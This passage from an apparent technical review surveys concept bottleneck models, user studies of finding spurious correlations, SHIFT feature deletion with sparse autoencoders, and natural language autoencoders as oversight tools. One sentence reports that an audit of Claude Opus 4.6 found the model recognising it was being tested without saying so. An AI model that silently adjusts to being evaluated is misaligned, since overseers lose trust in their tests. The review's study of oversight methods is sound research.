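| Standard bottleneck, all labels | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.86 |

Labelling about 1% of the shapes and faces gave much better concepts than leaving the labelling to a machine, and achieved most, but not all, of what full labelling did. The hybrid's confidence was also much closer to its actual accuracy than the other designs' confidence was to theirs, which should help any policy that directs the overseer to the least certain concept.

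One per cent can still be a lot of work, since labelling 39 traits on each of 340 faces takes 13,260 judgements. A simpler method, a linear classifier trained on the same embeddings and labels, matched or beat the hybrid on faces and skin when the embeddings came from another vision model, DINO.

Debole and colleagues describe the labels as expert supervision, but they took them from the datasets' existing records, so the bird labels again came from the crowd. The hybrid needs fewer supplied labels, but each one has more effect. A layperson who calls every buff breast "brown" would be a different case, because the program would repeat the mistake on similar birds.

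### Vocabularies written by machines

People wrote the vocabulary in all these experiments, but in *Language in a Bottle*, Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022) had GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, write it. They asked it to describe each class, such as what an axolotl looks like, and collected 500 sentences per class. A program split these into short phrases, removed the name of the class and kept about 50 phrases per class, favouring those that fitted few other classes and did not repeat each other. CLIP then scored every picture against every phrase.

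Yang and colleagues had Mechanical Turk workers check the phrases. For each of 11 datasets, the workers rated 100 phrases with large weights in the model, with three workers per phrase. When shown ten pictures of the class a phrase was supposed to describe, they judged on average that it fitted 24% of them. When shown the ten pictures that CLIP had scored highest for the phrase, they judged that it fitted only 14%. They marked 5% of phrases as not visual, 8% as nonsensical and 10% as containing words they didn't know.

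Those scores are low, partly because some datasets contain blurry pictures. Choosing phrases at random improved the second score to 22.5%. Selecting distinctive phrases produced more specific ones, and CLIP had more trouble recognising what they described. On ImageNet, a large collection of everyday pictures, GPT-3's phrases still beat phrases from Wikipedia and dictionary definitions on both measures, so text written by people isn't necessarily better.

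A crowd can reject "a trackpad or mouse" or "a Mohs hardness of 10" from a list of bird features, both of which Debole and colleagues found in published vocabularies. Other errors take domain expertise to catch. In Yang and colleagues' model, one of the leading phrases for the Barberton daisy gave it the scientific name of the common dandelion. For skin growths, "dark brown or black" was among the top three phrases for both melanoma and ordinary moles. Many of each are that color, so a layperson could apply the phrase correctly without helping the model tell them apart.

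High accuracy doesn't show that a model's concepts are meaningful. Yang and colleagues' model, which used machine-generated concepts, correctly identified 71.8% of the test photographs of birds, compared with 52.6% for an earlier design that used concepts written by people. But at 50 phrases per species, the model could contain up to 10,000 concepts, and Debole and colleagues suspect that a very long list lets a model preserve information about the answer even when the concepts mean nothing. With the dataset's own 112 concepts, Yang and colleagues' design scored 0.27.

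*CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) found that a general, ready-made list of concepts beat a list written by a language model by 2.3 to 2.9 percentage points in four image models. Its explanation is that language models add spurious correlations and made-up associations. But the general list was not an expert's either, since nobody had designed it for the task.

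Developers can also let a model find its own concepts and name them afterwards. Byrman (2025) repeated one such study in *Revisiting Discover-Then-Name Concept Bottleneck Models* and found that many of the concepts did not match their names. A better way of assigning names made the concepts easier for people to interpret but slightly reduced accuracy. However, the concepts that people picked in a study by Barker and colleagues were less useful to the model than its own.

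### Clinicians' lists and machines' lists

An expert's vocabulary should matter most in medicine. *Explainability Through Human-Centric Design for XAI in Lung Cancer Detection* (Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan, 2025) comes closest to testing this directly. Radiologists chose the concepts for one of the paper's chest X-ray models, and a program labelled the training images by searching the written reports for matching phrases. A competing design learned its concepts from X-rays and reports without expert help.

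On 3,590 test images, the radiologists' model found 88% of the concepts mentioned in the reports and the rival model found 85%. Precision differed more, at 77% for the radiologists' model and 60% for the rival. A radiologist with more than ten years' experience, who graded explanations for 60 of the X-rays, also found that the rival identified masses well but sometimes added irrelevant concepts.

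This comparison favours the radiologists' list. The test counted only phrases that a radiologist had selected, so the rival model would have got no credit for a useful concept outside that selection. Rafferty and colleagues also took the rival's five strongest concepts for every X-ray, even when the report mentioned fewer, which lowers precision. Even so, the rival missed barely more than the radiologists' model did. If that holds elsewhere, an expert would mainly need to remove concepts from a machine's list, which takes less time than writing a list from scratch.

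In *CGSM* (2026), Gemini 3, a Google language model, drafts phrases about the shape, edges, texture and position of lung lesions, and five clinicians independently rate each phrase out of ten. Phrases that average below six go back for rewriting. In *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (2026), the expert also grades the link between each concept and each disease as strong, weak or absent. Other models learn these links from data.

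Reviewing concept labels takes much longer than reviewing a list of concepts. *Improving ARDS Diagnosis Through Context-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes a model that diagnoses acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe form of lung failure, using concepts supplied by a language model. The researchers could not feasibly check all the concepts against experts' labels, so they checked three: pneumonia, pancreatitis and cardiac failure. Clinicians had labelled the syndrome itself, with 86% agreement on a sample of 100 patients.

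## Coarse concepts compared with fine ones

Developers need fewer concept labels if they make them coarser. One label can cover a whole class of pictures, or a broad concept such as "contains fruit" can replace five narrow ones. Both methods lose information, even if an expert supplies the labels.

### One label for a whole species

Koh and colleagues used a majority vote to give every bird of a species the same attributes, which cancels many of the crowdworkers' random mistakes. If crowdworkers were right 80% of the time and erred independently, the majority across 30 photographs would almost always be right.

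In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) trained the same model designs on species-level bird labels and on the original labels for each photograph. A standard bottleneck model identified 72.6% of the birds with the species-level labels and 58.2% with the original ones. A concept embedding model identified 76.9% and 67.5%, respectively.

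But the vote also removes real differences within some species, such as those between males and females or between adults and young birds. If most of the photographs show males, the females are labelled with the males' colours. Shin and colleagues note that voting can also make a model less fair.

The species labels match the crowdworkers' records of individual photographs for only about 82% of photograph and concept pairs. Counting only the records that crowdworkers were most certain about raises the match to 84%, so guessing explains little of the mismatch. In nearly two thirds of the mismatches, a crowdworker recorded a feature that the species label marks as absent. A common cause of the rest is that the feature is hidden from view, like the striped breast of a bird photographed from behind.

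Even if the crowdworkers' records were all correct, a person who reported the same features would score only 82% against the species labels, while Saralajew and colleagues' models score about 95%. If the person's reports replaced all the model's values, the measured concept accuracy would fall, even though every report was true. A model can score so far above 82% only by predicting what is typical of the species, whether or not the photograph shows it.

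The oracle in Park and colleagues' experiment could raise accuracy to 99.8% because a complete set of species labels practically identifies the species. When Saralajew and colleagues instead trained classifiers on the crowdworkers' records of each photograph, the best one identified only 37.5% of the birds. Mistakes in the records account for some of this gap, so a careful birdwatcher would probably do better. Still, Koh and colleagues were right to call their bird results optimistic.

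The training labels also affect what a model learns to detect for each concept. If every Savannah sparrow is labelled as having a striped chest, a model can get that label right by recognising the species from its head. To test this, Saralajew and colleagues built a model that computes each concept from one small patch of the photograph, and checked whether the patch lay near the right part of the bird. With species-level labels, the patch was near the right part 80% of the time for head concepts but only 18% of the time for body concepts. With labels for each photograph, this changed to 59% for head concepts and 46% for body concepts, though the patch was still rarely in the right place for tails (8%) and legs (4%).

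A person who looks at the chest and corrects "striped chest" may therefore overwrite a value that the model computed from the head. In the concept embedding model, which sees the whole picture, blurring the part that a concept describes lowered the concept's value by an average of only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, but changed the predicted species 19% of the time. An overseer reading the concepts would have seen almost no sign of what had changed. How much these problems harm corrections is unknown, because Saralajew and colleagues did not test any.

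### Classes that share every broad concept

Concepts can also be too broad, which strictly limits what correcting them can achieve. Suppose a model has to tell onion soup from carrot soup.

| | Contains vegetables | Contains onions |
|---|---|---|
| Onion soup | Yes | Yes |
| Carrot soup | Yes | No |

If "contains vegetables" is the only concept on the list, its true value is the same for both soups, so the function f receives the same input and must give the same answer. If the two soups are equally common, a model with perfectly corrected concepts is right half the time. A chef can't do better than a child here, because both would set the value to "yes". Adding "contains onions" to the list removes the problem, and either of them could probably set its value correctly.

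Hill and colleagues also test a more extreme case, in which a model has to add two handwritten digits from 0 to 6. Its two concepts are whether the first digit is greater than three and whether the second is. Their true values divide the pictures into only four groups, but there are 13 possible sums. If all digits are equally common, choosing the most frequent sum in each group gives the right answer for 13 of the 49 possible pairs, or 27%. The standard bottleneck model got 23% right, even though its concepts were almost perfect and an oracle would have had almost nothing to correct.

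A long list of broad concepts can do much better, because k yes-or-no concepts can separate up to 2ᵏ classes. For birds, Hill and colleagues replaced the exact colours with 32 concepts that record only whether each body part is light or dark. A standard bottleneck model still identified 65% of the birds, compared with 80% for an ordinary network. A person can supply such concepts without knowing words like "rufous". However, these labels again described the species as a whole, so labels based on what a person sees in one photograph might help less.

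A concept embedding model can get around the limit. On the digit task it got 92% of the sums right with the same two concepts. For each concept, the model computes two lists of numbers from the picture, one for "present" and one for "absent", and mixes them:

embedding = p × (present list) + (1 − p) × (absent list)

Here p is the model's probability that the concept is present. A correction sets p to 1 or 0 but leaves both lists unchanged, so the "present" list for "greater than three" can still carry information about whether the digit is a 4, a 5 or a 6. This leakage is useful here because there are so few concepts. But the overseer can only confirm that the digit is greater than three, and has no concept to correct if the model has mistaken a 5 for a 6.

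### How a few fine labels break the tie

The same limit applies to training. Suppose a model has to learn to tell cats from dogs, but the photographs it learns from are labeled only "pet". A model that gives a photograph a 90% chance of being a cat and a 10% chance of being a dog predicts "pet" with certainty. A model with the two percentages swapped does too, so more "pet" labels cannot establish which model is right.

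Zhang, Charoenphakdee and Sugiyama (2019) stated in *Learning from Indirect Observations* that, in general, training can recover the fine classes only if different probabilities for them always lead to different probabilities for the labels that people supply. Coarse labels alone do not meet this condition.

They tested it on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and combined the classes into four groups. For example, horses, cats and dogs became "domestic animal".

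| Training labels | Photographs classified correctly |
|---|---|
| 60,000 coarse | 38.7% |
| 60,000 coarse and 10,000 fine | 90.1% |
| 60,000 fine | 93.1% |

A model that always picked the right group and then guessed within it would get 40% right, so the first result is close to what the theory predicts. Adding fine labels for a sixth as many photographs closed most of the gap. Zhang and colleagues do not report a model trained on the 10,000 fine labels alone, so it isn't clear how much the coarse labels added. These labels are for answers, but the same argument applies to concepts. The hybrid method in the previous section also did well with human concept labels for about 1% of the shapes and faces.

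Someone who can't name the fine class can still provide extra information by ruling out other classes. A person who can't identify a sparrow, for example, may still be able to rule out a few species. In another test, each photograph had a coarse label and a label naming one class it did not belong to, such as "not a horse". Together these gave 88.4% accuracy, while the second kind alone gave only 67.3%.

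Fine labels may be worth paying for when cheaper, coarse labels make the estimates much less precise. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a coarse label that costs a tenth as much as a fine one but leaves the estimates with 100 times the variance.

### Finding narrow concepts inside broad ones

Since a concept embedding can carry details that its name doesn't mention, a program may be able to extract them. Hill and colleagues call their method for this Concept Splitting. One of their tests uses computer-generated pictures of kitchens, in which the model has to work out the recipe from the ingredients on view. The broad label "contains fruit" covers bananas, oranges, apples, pears and pineapples. The method works as follows:

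1. Train a concept embedding model on the recipes and the broad labels.
2. Run the model on the training pictures and collect its embeddings for "contains fruit". Keep the pictures where it detects fruit separate from those where it doesn't.
3. Train a sparse autoencoder on each collection. One of its features might be active mainly for apples and another mainly for bananas.
4. Treat each feature as a possible sub-concept, and label a picture as having it if the feature's activation passes a threshold.
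5. Name the useful sub-concepts, then train a new model on both the broad labels and the discovered ones.

The new model, a hierarchical concept embedding model, builds the "present" list for fruit from separate embeddings for apples, bananas and the other discovered kinds.

The person who supplies the broad labels never has to mention an apple, but someone still has to recognise what a feature stands for, which they can do by looking at pictures that activate it. In the digit task, a random sample of 16 pictures made it obvious that one feature meant "the top digit is 6". Recognising a feature that picks out one type of skin lesion would probably require a dermatologist.

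For most of their tests, Hill and colleagues used a program to name the features. It compared the features with a bank of fine concepts that they had held back from training, and discarded any feature that matched none of them well. The results of these tests therefore describe sub-concepts that somebody had already labelled.

The procedure for ImageNet was different. The broad concepts were 55 categories such as "plant", "tool" and "vehicle", and the vision-language model CLIP helped choose a name for each sub-concept from 20,000 common English words. Twenty volunteers, who needed no special knowledge, then checked the results. They accepted 68% of the names as examples of the broad category or as the same thing, compared with 4% of randomly chosen words. When asked whether a picture showed the named sub-concept, they said yes 55% of the time and no 39% of the time. An overseer who took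 these names literally would find many labels to correct, some of them because the sub-concept was badly named.

The next table compares models on five tasks. The first row measures how well the hierarchical model tells pictures with a discovered sub-concept from pictures without it. Guessing would score 0.5. The other rows give the share of correct answers.

| | Digits | Shapes | Birds | Animals | Kitchens |
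|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovered sub-concepts | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Hierarchical model | 92% | 87% | 74% | 98% | 65% |
| Concept embedding model, broad concepts only | 92% | 89% | 76% | 98% | 66% |
| Standard bottleneck, broad concepts only | 23% | 78% | 65% | 97% | 66% |

Splitting the concepts did not make the uncorrected answers more accurate. What it offers is finer detail for an overseer to read and correct.

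### Corrections at more than one level

The overseer corrects a broad concept in the hierarchical model by marking it present or absent, as in the older architecture. Marking a sub-concept absent sets its probability to zero. Marking it present sets its probability to one, sets the other sub-concepts in its group to zero, and marks the broad concept present too. This makes sense for digits, since a 6 can't also be a 5, but less sense for a kitchen with both apples and pears, where correctly marking apples present sets the probability of pears to zero.

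Hill and colleagues simulated corrections to both broad concepts and sub-concepts by setting them to their true values. Correcting the supplied broad concepts worked as well as it did in an ordinary concept embedding model. Many corrections to the discovered sub-concepts raised accuracy, but some had no effect or lowered it very slightly. On the bird and kitchen datasets, sub-concept corrections helped the hierarchical model more than a concept embedding model that had the same sub-concepts without the hierarchy.

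Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Digging Deeper*, added a third level, so that "fruit" can contain "apple" and "apple" can contain "red apple". Their autoencoder has a small set of features under each main feature that can be active only when the main one is. They also changed the kitchen recipes so that the variety matters. Apple crumble now requires one particular kind of apple, while a salad can include any of the other four.

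In the new kitchens, the model scored 0.80 on its second level, sub-concepts such as "apple", and 0.79 on its third, varieties such as "red apple". It identified 58% of the recipes, compared with 57% for the two-level model and 60% for a standard bottleneck with only the broad concepts. Even where recipes depended on the variety, finding the varieties did not improve the uncorrected answers.

Correcting the discovered concepts didn't reliably help either. Some corrections did nothing and others reduced accuracy, particularly in the new kitchens. Hill and colleagues suspect that the discovered labels are inaccurate or biased. If so, the model has learned a meaning of "red apple" slightly different from the overseer's, and a true correction can mislead it, much as happened with Skirzyński and colleagues' models trained on machine labels. Corrections to the broad concepts, whose labels did not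 come from the autoencoder, again worked as well as in the two-level model.

Broad corrections can also save work, because each one can rule out a lot at once. *Formal Concept Lattices are Good Semantic Scaffolds for Concept-Based Learning* (2026) arranges concepts in layers from general to specific. On 100 ImageNet classes, correcting concepts at the level of detail where the mistake arose worked better than correcting them all in the final layer, and correcting general concepts raised accuracy the most per correction. But the test used only pictures the model had misclassified, so no correction could make a right answer wrong.

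In *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), switching off a broad concept also switches off everything under it. If a model wrongly detects an animal, one click removes "animal", "dog" and any other animals on the list. Most people can make that correction without being able to tell breeds apart. But a wrong click also does more damage. If an overseer overlooks a small dog in the background and switches off "animal", the model's correct "dog" is erased as well.

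## User studies of finding and removing concepts a model should not use

Correcting a concept on one photograph does not change the model. To stop a model from relying on a concept it shouldn't use, the overseer has to notice that the model uses it and then remove it for every future case. Noticing is hard because a model that relies on a spurious correlation often gives right answers on the data its developers have. For example, a model that detects arthritis from a hospital's tag on the X-ray can look accurate as long as the tag correlates with the disease.

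### Dogs on assigned backgrounds

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) describes an early test of whether people notice when a model uses concepts it should not. The researchers recruited 54 people through a university mailing list, more than 80% of whom reported experience with machine learning, and asked them to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The models sorted photographs of dogs into ten breeds. Participants saw each photograph, the model's answer and a heat map of the parts of the photograph that influenced it. They then rated whether the model was ready to sell, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

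One model had learned a shortcut because the researchers had given each dog breed its own background in the training photographs, such as snow for the Great Pyrenees and a canyon for the beagle. They also tested the model on photographs with these backgrounds, so its answers were unlikely to reveal the shortcut. The table shows the average ratings for three ways of computing the heat map.

| Heat map | Sound model | Model that relied on backgrounds |
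|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3.9 | 2.4 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2.8 | 3.1 |

With two of the three types of heat map, participants rated the faulty model well below the sound one, though some still recommended it. With the third type, they rated the faulty model slightly higher. For every type, most participants said the map did not highlight the part of the image they expected, but many of them were still unsure what to do about it. The study had no group without heat maps, so it can't show how much the maps contributed to the low ratings.

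Participants had much less trouble rejecting models that gave wrong answers. They firmly rejected a model trained on random labels, one whose last layer the researchers had reset, and one shown breeds it had never seen. They mostly based these decisions on the breed names and paid little attention to the heat maps. Adebayo and colleagues warn that this may depend on the task, since people who know dogs can see when a breed is wrong. A layperson could not spot errors in a model's X-ray diagnoses this way.

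### What a hint is worth

Two years later, much the same team tested whether people do better when they know what kind of fault to look for (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022, *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*). They randomly divided 200 participants into two groups and told only one group about possible spurious signals. Participants again rated dog classifiers from 1 to 5. They saw heat maps, scores for how much the model relied on named concepts, the training images that most influenced an answer, or no explanation. The table gives the median ratings.

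| What participants saw | Sound model, no hint | Sound model, hint | Faulty model, no hint | Faulty model, hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

With the hint alone, the faulty model's median rating stayed at 4. With concept scores alone, it fell to 3, the middle of the scale. It fell below 3 only among people who had both.

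But the hint also made people more suspicious of the sound model. Among those who saw concept scores, it lowered the median rating of both models by one point on a five-point scale, so the gap between them stayed the same. Among those who saw no explanation, people given the hint rated the sound model below the faulty one. Medians on such a short scale are crude, and a one-point change may not mean much. But the hint may have made people stricter without making them better at telling a good model from a bad one.

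We cannot tell from this study whether tool expertise helps, because Adebayo and colleagues do not report the ratings by experience. The participants included 30 machine-learning researchers, 21 practitioners and 50 others who knew the field well, while 47 had limited familiarity with it and 52 had none. The 2020 results suggest that experience is not always enough, since most of the participants in that study were experienced and still hesitated over the model that relied on backgrounds.

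### Why the overseer has to suspect something first

The concept scores came from a method called TCAV, which can only test concepts that somebody thinks of. To test for a hospital tag, a person first collects images with such tags. A simple classifier then learns to separate the model's activations on those images from its activations on others, which gives a direction for "hospital tag". The score depends on how the model's output responds to a small step in that direction:

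sensitivity = gradient of the class score · concept direction

Adebayo and colleagues tried this on a model that estimates a child's stage of development from an X-ray of the hand. They had trained the model to rely on a hospital tag by adding the tag to the training images of children before puberty. When they tested the concept "hospital tag", the scores showed this reliance. When they tested only the anatomical concepts a radiologist would inspect, such as the wrist, they could not distinguish the faulty model's scores from a sound model's. A radiologist's list of concepts would therefore have missed the fault. The method also had trouble detecting a model that relied on a blurred background, even when the researchers tested for blur.

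A different problem with heat maps is that an overseer who already suspects a tag might well conclude that a model relies on it when it doesn't. The researchers measured how closely each heat map resembled one that highlights only the tag, with 1 meaning identical. For dog photographs with a tag, SmoothGrad maps scored 0.76 if the model relied on the tag and 0.73 if it didn't.

To confirm which models were faulty, the researchers used a much simpler test. They took images that the model had not assigned to the tagged class, added the tag, and counted how many the model now assigned to that class:

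spurious score = share of these images that move to the tagged class

They counted a model as faulty if the score was above 85% and as sound if it was below 10% for every signal and class. Anyone who can paste a tag onto a picture could run this test with no explanation tool and hardly any tool expertise, but they would first have to think of the tag, which is the difficult part.

Domain expertise can help an overseer notice a spurious signal, but so can knowing how the data was collected. Adebayo and colleagues mention a model for detecting hip fractures that relied on the type of scanner. A technician who knows which patients go to which scanner might suspect this sooner than an orthopaedic surgeon would. But Adebayo and colleagues hold that deciding whether a signal is spurious ultimately takes domain expertise. A mark on an X-ray might be an irrelevant label or a sign of disease, and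 a layperson may not know which.

### Starting from the model's mistakes

A program can also suggest which features to examine. *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (Singla, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) describes Barlow, a tool that searches for visual features whose presence or absence is associated with errors. For example, a standard image model was wrong about 21% of the photographs it labelled as Rhodesian ridgebacks, a breed of dog. Among those in which a feature that seemed to detect dog collars was weak, the error rate was 32%. Barlow shows the user the photographs that activate the feature most strongly, along with heat maps and versions of the photographs altered to exaggerate the feature. The user then has to work out what the feature is and whether the model should rely on it.

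Describing the features took little expertise. Singla and colleagues collected 5,971 descriptions of 1,200 features from 312 crowdworkers. For more than 800 features, the workers' average ratings for ease of understanding and for confidence in their descriptions were above the midpoint.

The researchers then asked 14 machine-learning practitioners at Microsoft to each examine the model's mistakes on two classes of images. All 14 could describe the features for at least one class, and ten could do so for both. They also identified several surprising shortcuts. One participant concluded that the model was using a hair detector to recognise seat belts. Another suspected that it recognised water jugs only in professional photographs or against clean backgrounds.

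Crowdworkers might have been able to make these judgments too, since knowing that hair isn't part of a seat belt doesn't require machine-learning expertise, but the study didn't test this. It also didn't compare the practitioners' judgments with an independent record of which features were spurious, so their accuracy is unknown. Each participant started with a class whose features crowdworkers had found easy to describe, which made the task easier.

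Even after recognising a feature, the overseer has to choose the right remedy. The same image model often failed to recognise purses without buckles. Singla and colleagues say that the model gives the buckle too much weight, but they don't call it spurious, since buckles are part of many purses. Deleting "buckle" would remove useful information, so adding photographs of purses without buckles would be a better fix. The practitioners' most popular remedy was to collect more data.

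Barlow relies on a model's mistakes. If every photograph of a ridgeback included a collar, the model might never make a mistake because a collar was missing, and Barlow would have nothing to report. A hospital tag is most dangerous in this same situation, when it appears in every image of a class.

People may fail to find a fault because they lack skill or because the explanation doesn't contain the answer. Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, offer a way to tell which. They train a program on the same information participants would see and test whether it can answer the question, such as whether a model's training data contained a systematic error. If the program can't learn to answer it, a more expert reader probably couldn't either. In their comparisons with real users, explanations that helped the program much more than others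 also helped people more.

### Deleting features by hand

Once the overseer knows what to remove, a standard bottleneck model makes the removal simple. Somebody sets the concept's weight to zero, though as the cartoon robots showed, this can also discard a value that an overseer could have usefully corrected. Most language models have no such list of weights. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, introduced a method for them called Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming, or SHIFT. It works as follows:

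1. Sparse autoencoders split the model's activations into features.
2. A program finds the features that affect the answer and arranges them in a graph.
3. A person looks at these features and marks the ones that have nothing to do with the task.
4. The program sets the marked features to zero whenever the model runs.

The last step is simple because a sparse autoencoder approximates the activations by a sum, in which each feature's activity c multiplies a fixed direction f:

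activations ≈ c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + … + constant

Setting c₁ to zero removes the first feature's contribution and leaves the others in place.

The standard test uses short biographies labelled with each person's profession and gender. The training biographies might include only male professors and female nurses. A classifier that reads the language model's activations can then learn to predict profession from gender, and it will do badly on female professors and male nurses. In a made-up example, the classifier adds up a score from each feature and answers "nurse" if the total is positive and "professor" if it is negative. A female professor's biography gets +3 from a feature that detects feminine pronouns and −2 from one that detects lecturing, so the total is +1 and the answer is "nurse". Removing the pronoun feature changes the total to −2 and the answer to "professor".

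An overseer can judge which concepts are relevant when the training data can't settle it. If all the professors are men and all the nurses are women, gender and profession predict the labels equally well, and more data of the same kind won't show which one the developer wanted the classifier to use. A person can settle this by deciding that pronouns are irrelevant. Marks and colleagues report that deleting the features a person judged irrelevant made the classifier generalise better. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a person removes feminine-pronoun detectors from a model that separates doctors from nurses.

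This decision takes very little domain expertise, because nearly everyone knows that a person's pronoun doesn't determine whether they are a nurse. Deciding whether a model that grades arthritis should use swelling would take far more. SHIFT reduces the need for model knowledge, since the program finds the features that affect the model's output and the person only has to judge them. Someone with tool expertise still has to train the autoencoders and compute the graph.

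### A benchmark without the person

Human judgement is slow to collect, so researchers turned SHIFT into an automatic test of sparse autoencoders. Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, describe how it works. A second classifier learns to predict gender from the activations. The program ranks the features by how much they contribute to that prediction and deletes the top 20. It then measures how well a classifier can predict profession on biographies in which gender and profession are balanced:

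score = (accuracy after deletion − accuracy before) / (accuracy with balanced training data − accuracy before)

A score of 0 means that the deletions didn't help, and a score of 1 means that they worked as well as training on balanced data. If accuracy is 60% before deletion and would be 90% with balanced data, a score of 0.5 means that accuracy is 75% after deletion.

Gadgil and colleagues compared one large autoencoder with two ways of combining eight smaller ones. In the first, the eight differ only in their random starting values. In the second, called boosting, each autoencoder learns to reconstruct what the previous ones missed.

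| Professions | One large autoencoder | Eight with different starts | Eight with boosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professor or nurse | 0.047 | 0.021 | 0.066 |
| Architect or journalist | 0.006 | 0.004 | 0.013 |
| Surgeon or psychologist | 0.037 | 0.014 | 0.045 |
| Attorney or teacher | 0.021 | 0.003 | 0.029 |

Boosting did best on all four pairs, but its highest score was only 0.066. In the example above, that would raise accuracy from 60% to about 62%. The language model had only 70 million parameters, so the results may not hold for larger models. Still, they show that deleting the 20 features most closely tied to gender can leave most of the problem in place.

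The combination with different starting values probably did worst because the eight autoencoders had learned many similar features. If more than 20 features carry information about gender, deleting 20 leaves the rest. A person who deletes one feature for feminine pronouns and stops would have the same problem. The overseer needs to check the model's behaviour after a deletion, because a feature with a convincing label may not be the only one of its kind.

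Better autoencoders may make deletion more effective. Each feature has one set of weights that detects it and another that writes it back into the activations, and standard training lets the two diverge. In *Aligned Training*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) force them to agree. On the same kind of benchmark, this improved results for one small language model at every setting tested. For a larger model, Gemma 2 2B, it helped except when very few features were active at a time, when standard training did slightly better.

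Two autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starts often learn quite different features. An overseer who has learned what one autoencoder's features mean may therefore find that their list of features to delete is useless for the next one. Aligned training made the features more consistent, which should help some of that knowledge carry over.

These benchmark scores are weak evidence of how much expertise the job takes. The program starts with gender labels for the biographies, so somebody has already identified the fault. The participants who got a hint from Adebayo and colleagues had similar help, but the program also has a labelled example of the problem in every biography.

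### When a feature's label does not predict the effect of deleting it

In SHIFT, a person decides whether to delete a feature based on its apparent meaning. But people usually infer that meaning from the texts that activate the feature, not from its effect on the output. A feature that is active in texts about nurses might raise the model's probability of predicting "nurse", lower it, or leave it unchanged.

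Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, measured how serious this problem is. They ranked features by how strongly their activity was associated with the model's answers. In one example, the language model Gemma 2 9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 34.9% as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Deleting the top-ranked feature hardly changed this probability, but deleting the 23rd raised it to 40.3%. They chose this example afterwards as an illustration, but the overall results are consistent with it.

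The main experiments covered four pairs of language models and autoencoders. For each feature, the researchers predicted in two ways whether deleting it would raise or lower the probability of the answer. The first used a regression, which estimates how the answer's probability varies with the feature's activity across ordinary prompts. The second used the model's gradient, a measure of how sensitive its output is to small changes in the activations:

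predicted effect = average of (change to the activations · gradient of the output)

Among deletions that had any effect, the gradient predicted the right direction in 91–97% of cases and the regression in only 17–35%, which is worse than guessing. Some of the regression's failures are probably cases where it predicted no change. It used only the feature's activity on the last token of the prompt (roughly, the last word), so it would predict no effect for a feature that was active only on earlier tokens.

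Seeing more examples of when a feature is active won't necessarily solve this. Guo and colleagues prove that two models can behave identically on every ordinary prompt and still respond differently to the same deletion, because the deletion produces activations that no ordinary prompt does. An overseer can find out how a model will respond only by looking inside it or making the deletion.

This objection is strongest against an overseer who reads a long list of labels and deletes whatever sounds wrong. Guo and colleagues tested activity statistics rather than written labels, but a label based on the same activity has the same weakness. The objection applies less to SHIFT because it first uses gradients to find the features that affect the answer. The person then only has to judge whether the model should be using each feature, and a domain expert can do that without being able to predict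 what deleting it would do.

Even gradients give only a rough guide to what deleting a feature will do, because they describe small changes and deleting a very active feature is a large one. The simplest precaution is to delete the feature and compare the model's answers before and after on some held-out examples. For this, an overseer needs data from outside the biased training set but no theory of how the model works.

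### Activations in plain language

All these methods expect the overseer to interpret features, scores or heat maps. A natural language autoencoder produces ordinary sentences instead. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced the method at Anthropic. It uses two language models, both of which start as copies of the one under study. The first turns an activation into a written description, and the second tries to recover the activation from the description alone. Developers train the two together to reduce the difference:

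error = (original activation − reconstructed activation)²

The second model can reconstruct the activation only if the description contains useful information about it. This training doesn't explicitly reward descriptions for being true or easy to understand, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative as training went on.

The descriptions can include traits of a user that the model has inferred from context, such as gender or occupation. Someone checking the profession classifier might therefore read that the language model represents the subject of a biography as a woman, without searching thousands of features for pronoun detectors. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method also revealed cases where the model recognised that it was being tested but didn't mention it.

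This could supply the hint that most participants in the dog experiments lacked. An overseer who has never thought of hospital tags might see one mentioned in a description, then paste a tag onto other X-rays to test whether it changes the model's output. No experiment has yet shown that laypeople can do this. In the tests described below, a language model usually reads the descriptions and answers the questions.

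### How reliable the descriptions are

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested the method on an open model, Qwen3-8B. In one test, they asked Qwen about facts that its activations seem to contain but that it can't report well, such as the native language of an essay's author. They gave it either the text or descriptions of its own activations on that text, and worded the question in 32 ways. Qwen was more accurate with the descriptions for almost every wording. A much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, did far better from the text alone, so descriptions add less when the reader is a capable model.

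Bazzani and Mossing ran another test that comes close to the problem of spurious correlations. They gave Qwen 30 multiple-choice questions in which a black square marked the correct option, followed by one in which it marked a wrong option. When Qwen got the last question wrong, a language model read a description of Qwen's activations and judged whether the square had caused the error. The researchers checked this judgment by removing the square from the last question and seeing whether Qwen's answer changed.

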